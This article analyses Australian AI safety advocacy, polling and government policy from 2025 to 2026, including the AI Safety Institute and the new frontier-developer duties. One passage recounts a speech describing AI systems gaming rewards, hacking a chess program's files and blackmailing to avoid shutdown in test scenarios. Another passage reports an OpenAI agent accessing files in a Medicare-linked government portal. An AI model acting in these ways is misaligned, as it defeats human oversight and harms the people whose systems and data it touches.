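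Noetel's article gives the inputs to the calculation but does not show how they were combined. For aviation, it gives a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. For AI, it gives a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which it attributes to forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, and a range of 2% to 25% from AI researchers and company heads.

Noetel's multiples appear to compare yearly deaths, since the article opens with an image of five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. Four thousand times 150 deaths is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, enough to fill five aircraft with roughly 330 people each. The article gives the risk per flight just before the multiples, so a reader would naturally assume that Noetel divided by that figure, but the results don't match. A 2% chance spread over 75 years is about 1 in 3,750 a year, which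 is 8,000 times the risk of one flight, and a 12% chance comes to 48,000 times.

Working backwards from yearly deaths shows how large a catastrophe would have to be to produce the multiples. The table pairs the lower multiple with the 2% estimate and the higher one with the 12% estimate, which is the most natural reading of the article, though not certain.

| Step | Lower multiple | Higher multiple |
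|---|---|---|
| AI risk relative to aviation | 4,000 times | 30,000 times |
| Average deaths a year (multiple × 150) | 600,000 | 4.5 million |
| Total over 75 years | 45 million | About 340 million |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Deaths needed in that catastrophe (total ÷ chance) | About 2.3 billion | About 2.8 billion |

On this reading, "catastrophe" means the death of more than a quarter of humanity. If Noetel had meant extinction, a 2% chance would have given a multiple of about 14,000. He may have used other estimates or adjusted these, so the reconstruction is good evidence for the aviation figure he used but not for the exact AI figure.

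The comparison is a poor measurement. The 150 airline deaths a year are a count of people who died, whereas the 600,000 is an average over possible futures, most of which include no such catastrophe. The picture of daily crashes hides this, and so does Noetel's statement that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, since the forecasts run to 2100 and cover systems that nobody has built. The 600,000 deaths are also worldwide, and Australia's share by population would be about 2,000 a year. The comparison divides a summary of expert belief by a real-world frequency. Noetel's own team was more careful in the Delphi study, where Saeri and colleagues wrote that their panel's averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

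Good Ancestors and the Delphi study also define "catastrophic" differently. Good Ancestors has used it for events with more than 1,000 deaths. In the Delphi study, it means more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The experts in that study gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. An advocate who quoted that 10% beside Noetel's 2% would be comparing very different events.

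Still, AI would come out riskier than flying even if the forecasters' estimates were a thousand times too high. AI would match aviation's 150 deaths a year if it caused an expected total of about 11,000 deaths between now and 2100. A catastrophe that killed 2.3 billion people would produce that expected total at a probability of only about 1 in 200,000. The disagreement is over whether anyone can assign a meaningful probability to such an event, and Noetel's calculation doesn't settle that.

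It is also unclear whether the 94% were thinking of deaths per year. People may associate aviation with inspectors, crash investigations and licensed pilots. The coalition made that comparison in its 2025 letter, and it is easier to defend than the multiples.

### How other polls compare

Polls by other organisations also show that many Australians are uneasy about AI, though the share depends heavily on the answer options. Lyons-Jones, who oversees the annual poll of the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, reports that 64% think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. By November 2026 the figure was 65%, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found only 46% on a similar question. Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation,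 commissioned that survey of 2,010 adults.

| Poll | Date | More risk or harm | More benefit | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute | March 2026 | 64% | 34% | Almost none |
| Safe AI Campaign | January 2026 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| Roy Morgan (problems created or solved) | October 2025 | 65% | 35% | None |

The "unsure" answers explain much of the difference. Among people in the Safe AI Campaign survey who took a side, 58% thought the risks greater, which narrows the gap with Lowy from 18 points to six. The remaining gap could come from the wording, since Lowy asked about "potential" risks and benefits to society, or from differences between the samples. The "unsure" answers also affect how the result should be described. In *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, Minderoo's summary, Calabrese wrote that "most" Australians say the risks outweigh the benefits,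 but fewer than half of the respondents in Minderoo's own survey said so.

The polls also differ on the trend. Lowy's figure rose 12 points in two years and Roy Morgan's rose eight points between 2023 and 2025, but the Safe AI Campaign's stayed at 46% from August 2025 to January 2026. Opinion may have shifted mostly before August 2025, or those who became more worried may be people who would otherwise have answered "unsure".

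Answers about regulation are just as sensitive to the options offered. When the Safe AI Campaign offered strict rules, minimal rules or a "balanced approach", 53% chose balance and 36% strict rules. The pollster then asked the balanced group which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Adding those who leaned towards strict rules brought the total to 69%. SARA's 2025 questions, which had no middle option in the reported results, produced similar figures. In that survey, 74% worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much, and 72% put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. The coalition could fairly say that about seven in ten Australians lean towards caution, but not that seven in ten have asked for strict rules.

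The surveys nearly contradict each other on which risks matter most. In SARA, unsafe and misaligned AI ranked highest, and surveillance and bias ranked lowest. In the Safe AI Campaign's list of 17 worries, 82% of respondents were concerned about privacy breaches and surveillance and 81% about unreliable or biased outputs. Only 68% were concerned about AI "becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it", which came second to last. The wording of the item on control could have skewed the answers in both surveys. SARA's item described AI that is unsafe, untrustworthy and at odds with human values, which would worry almost anyone. The Safe AI Campaign's mention of consciousness may have put off people who fear losing control of AI but think a conscious machine is science fiction.

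The Safe AI Campaign also asked people to name the biggest risk in their own words, which avoids the problem. Job losses came first with 22%, followed by misinformation and privacy at 15% each, crime at 11% and loss of control at 10%. Bias got 2%. SARA's finding that bias worries Australians less than specialists might expect is probably right, but the survey seems to have understated their concern about surveillance and overstated how much they think about AI escaping control.

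None of these polls shows how much AI matters to voters compared with the cost of living, health or housing. The closest evidence is from a Safe AI Campaign survey in which respondents separately rated the personal importance of ten issues, nearly all of them about technology. AI came eighth, with 68% calling it very or moderately important, while 87% said the same of digital privacy and 83% of the future of employment. These ratings do not show what respondents would give up for progress on AI. In the same survey, only 9% had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, two months after the government announced the institute. After the pollster described the institute, 57% expected it to be effective.

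## Other Australian groups and the government's decisions of 2025 and 2026

Churches, business lobbyists, digital rights campaigners and academics have also asked Australian governments to act on AI, often for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Their requests overlapped with the coalition's, so it is hard to say who influenced the government when it announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and binding duties for frontier AI companies a year later.

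### Groups near the coalition, and groups further off

Some of the groups closest to the coalition do little campaigning. AI Safety Australia and New Zealand builds a community of people who work in the field or hope to. Harmony Intelligence, whose chief executive testified beside Sadler in 2024, tests AI models. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, now works with the government's institute on what happens when many AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, interact. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, which can jam even when every driver obeys the rules. The researchers are also studying how a malicious instruction or a mistake by one agent can spread to others, and people can think all this work worthwhile without holding any view on human extinction.

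Other campaigners have asked for more than the coalition does. In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, which worked with Roy Morgan on that year's poll, wanted to halt development of more powerful systems. In October 2025 an international statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 126,000 people, including Australians, signed it. The coalition cited the statement a month later as a sign of how worried experts were, but did not ask the Australian Government to support a ban.

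Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns for people's rights online, wants much the same law as the coalition, but for different reasons. Its *Media Release* (2025) calls for separate AI legislation and mandatory guardrails, including risk-management plans and testing. It lists harms that are already happening: biased medical systems, chatbots that promote suicide or encourage delusions, sexual deepfakes and disinformation. It also objects to the water that data centres use.

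The two groups can support the same Act, but they would draft it differently. A hospital tool that misjudges women's symptoms may run on a model that isn't advanced enough to fall under rules for frontier models. Hospital rules, in turn, would not address a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

Academics who study present harms have become less dismissive of frontier risks since Tim Miller called talk of extinction a distraction in 2023. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, responded to Charlton's speech in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), republished by ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. She began with scams, voice cloning and chatbots that had isolated teenagers, then turned to AI agents that nobody yet knows how to control. She did not ask the government to choose between these problems,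 but argued that it was spending too little and that the public conversation was too narrow. She wanted help for people who lack access to digital services, and a digital duty of care that would oblige technology companies to prevent online harms.

The Safe AI Campaign, backed by Minderoo Foundation, has a similarly broad agenda. The Greens have been the coalition's largest ally among the political parties.

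### The church postcards

The Uniting Church's Queensland synod and its Victoria and Tasmania synod, which are regional councils, ran a postcard campaign with Good Ancestors and its partners. The campaign took the coalition's requests to people who are not experts. Church members could order the postcards or paste the same text into an email to Ayres.

The text opens with a complaint that the coalition's own letters do not make. The sender worries that technology corporations have skewed the debate by playing down AI's dangers. After welcoming the promised AI Safety Institute, the sender asks the government for three things:

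- the safety measures in the National AI Plan, including biosecurity safeguards and a plan for responding to AI incidents
- an Artificial Intelligence Act that obliges developers to minimise the risks of their products
- mandatory reporting of significant AI-related harms by the companies that sell AI

The Act was the coalition's second election request, and biosecurity is a long-standing interest of Good Ancestors, so the list clearly shows the charity's influence. The Uniting Church in Australia supported mandatory reporting for more general reasons, arguing that reports would give regulators evidence, provide early warning and build public trust. The card doesn't mention extinction or catastrophe. A churchgoer could sign it out of concern about corporate power or a grandchild's use of a chatbot, and still add to the pressure for the law that Sadler wanted.

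That breadth helps recruit people but limits what a minister can learn from the cards. A large number of cards would show that voters outside universities and technology companies care about AI regulation, but not that they share the coalition's view of which risks matter most. The number of people who sent one is unknown.

### The AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they promised a "hub of AI safety expertise" that would assess new AI capabilities, advise on changes to the law and work with foreign institutes.

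Australians for AI Safety responded the same day with *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), in which Sadler said that everyone he had spoken to that morning was "incredibly excited". The researchers quoted beside him set conditions. Noetel wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI and had "credibility in Silicon Valley", because the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. Saeri wanted enough money for skilled staff and computing power, and a mission statement centred on frontier risks. He said the institute had to concentrate on the AI challenges likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm.

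The government gave the institute a wider brief than that. According to *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the government's National AI Plan, the institute covers both "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from a model's capabilities and the way developers build and train it. Downstream harms are what people experience when someone uses it. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, became the institute's head. Weatherall reported that at the July 2026 forum Conroy described plans to work on frontier risks and immediate harms, with attention to the most marginalised Australians.

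The institute has a small budget for its wide brief. The Australian Government gave it $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, rising to $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Both annual figures are just under $8 million, the lowest estimate Good Ancestors had given the Treasury. By Weatherall's figures, Canada spends about A$10 million a year on its institute and Singapore A$11 million, while Britain allocated around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. Speakers at the forum strongly supported a bigger budget for the Australian institute.

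Saeri's point about focus matters because the institute has so little money. A few staff who test a frontier model for hacking ability one month and advise on biased hiring software the next may do neither very well. But an institute that ignored harms Australians could see would have trouble defending even a small budget, and regulators need technical help with those harms.

The institute's early work was close to what the coalition wanted. In July Charlton said that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations". It had gained access to British and Canadian testing methods in May through agreements with those countries' institutes. It was also supporting a project at CSIRO, the national science agency, on how people can oversee and check AI systems as they become very capable. Its staff included people who had worked at the British institute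 and Google DeepMind.

Paul Salmon, who had publicly backed both of the coalition's requests before the 2025 election, including its call for an institute, was to start that month as the institute's safety science research lead. He is a leading researcher on how complex systems fail, which is reason enough to hire him, and his appointment is not evidence that the coalition influenced the decision.

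### The National AI Plan and the case against an AI Act

On 2 December 2025, a week after announcing the institute, the government released its National AI Plan, which did not grant the coalition's second request. AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released* reported that Labor had rejected a standalone AI law, the approach Husic had pushed as minister. Existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, discrimination and other subjects would remain the basis for regulating AI, and existing regulators would keep responsibility for AI in their own fields.

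The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had made the case for this in August 2025. It wanted the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails until reviews had established where current law fell short. It thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, for cases where regulators could neither adapt existing law nor rely on rules that applied to every technology. The argument starts from the fact that AI is often a new way of doing harm that is already illegal. Fraud is illegal even if a chatbot writes the email, and a lender may not discriminate even if an algorithm recommends it. A second set of rules for the same conduct would add costs and uncertainty, and might put businesses off useful technology.

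Good Ancestors had an expert survey on Australian law ready within weeks. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) promoted it as the gap analysis the government had asked for. The vast majority of the experts found current law inadequate against all five threats. The charity that ran the survey is an advocacy group, and its chief executive was the lead author of the survey report, so the percentages deserve some caution.

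Sadler's accompanying argument does not depend on them. He said nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should oversee AI in medical devices, but he was concerned that no regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. Sector regulators supervise uses, and a general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody applies it. If a model is trained overseas and turns out to be good at breaking into computers, a consumer or medicines regulator has little reason to look at it before something goes wrong.

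In the plan, the Australian Government told regulators to report gaps in the law to the new institute and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation. Digital Rights Watch replied that this was "not good enough to keep Australians safe".

The Greens called Labor's National AI Plan a betrayal. DIGI, an industry association whose members include Meta, TikTok and Google, welcomed it, according to Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*.

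### From the July speeches to the November duties

By the middle of 2026 ministers were talking about frontier risks much as the coalition had. In his July speech Charlton described a game-playing system that drove its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and a model that hacked a chess program's files when it was losing. He also described a test in which a model managing a fictional company's email used blackmail in 96% of trials to avoid a shutdown, though he stressed that researchers had engineered that case. He said the time to act was while such behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab".

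He still defended the December plan, saying that rules applied by regulators who knew their sectors were "faster rules", not fewer. In the same week, Albanese (2026) went further in *AI in Australia's interests*, announcing mandatory Australian Standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his own department. Most of the detail concerned data centres, which would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and artists' control over the use of their work. Albanese did not mention testing frontier models or reporting incidents. Inside Story traced the intervention to pressures that had little to do with catastrophic risk: states competing for investment, technology companies complaining of incoherence, and a Labor Party split between people who wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions and people who wanted tight control.

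Neither man knew that an OpenAI agent had already accessed files in a government portal for health statistics. EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026) dates the incident to 18 June. The portal is linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Albanese later said the direct implications were minor, but that a similar breach elsewhere might be more serious.

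The government ordered a rapid review and, on 10 November 2026, accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Albanese announced a regulator and six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. As Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported, companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
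- notify the government rapidly of incidents

The regulator could impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies would then be legally obliged to give the institute the access that Noetel had expected it to negotiate for. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from engaging in harmful conduct, but the government has agreed only to consider changes to the criminal law.

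None of this is law yet, and reports differ on when it will be. In July Albanese said the government aimed to introduce legislation on the standards to Parliament in early 2027. CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reported this as a plan to pass the legislation by then. After the November announcement, Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027, while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) said the government had set no date for introducing it. Albanese's statement is the best guide, and because the duties belong to the same set of standards, early 2027 is probably the target for introducing them. Parliament could take much longer to pass them.

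The duties give the coalition part of its second request. It had asked for an Act covering high-risk AI, but these rules apply only to the companies that develop the most advanced models. A bank or hospital that uses AI would still answer to existing regulators. The rules would address few of the harms Digital Rights Watch listed, though Rowland, Wells and colleagues set out separate government work on consumer safety in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. For people worried mainly about catastrophic risk, the government has chosen the more important part. It has also avoided the single set of guardrails for every developer and user that Good Ancestors warned against in 2024.

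### Who influenced the decisions

In the November 2025 release, Sadler said the institute "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" by the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of Parliament. The coalition had repeatedly asked for one, from the 2024 Senate inquiry, where Pocock took up the idea, to Ayres's first day as minister, six months before he announced the institute.

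But the same release lists other supporters, including the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute and Electronic Frontiers Australia. A business lobby's request for a safety body may well reassure an industry minister more than a letter from people worried about catastrophe. Australia's place in the international network of institutes also became more awkward as other members built their own. Ayres and Charlton did not credit any advocate in their announcement.

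Most likely, Australia would have set up some kind of institute eventually, and the coalition helped keep politicians' attention on the idea until it did. The coalition seems to have had less influence on the details, since the government chose a broader mission than Saeri wanted and a budget below Good Ancestors' lowest estimate. An institute was also much cheaper than the Act, the coalition's other request, and agreeing to it may have made it easier for ministers to refuse the Act a week later.

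There is clearer evidence that the Medicare breach prompted the 2026 duties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) described the regulator as a response to the breach, and Albanese told reporters that such an incident "can't be allowed to happen again". The coalition had been asking for binding rules since March 2025, and the government rejected them that December. In July 2026 the government promised mandatory standards but did not mention frontier safety duties. It announced those duties two months after learning of the breach. The coalition's request had not changed in that time, so it cannot explain the timing.

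Advocates may still have influenced which measures the government chose. The Uniting Church's postcards had asked for mandatory reporting, and Digital Rights Watch had asked for testing. The measures may also have come from other countries' rules, which Albanese had said in July that Australia could learn from. A government can more easily require independent evaluation when it already employs evaluators, so if the coalition brought the institute forward by even a year, it made the November duties more practical without causing them. The full review might show where the duties came from, but the government has not released it, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.
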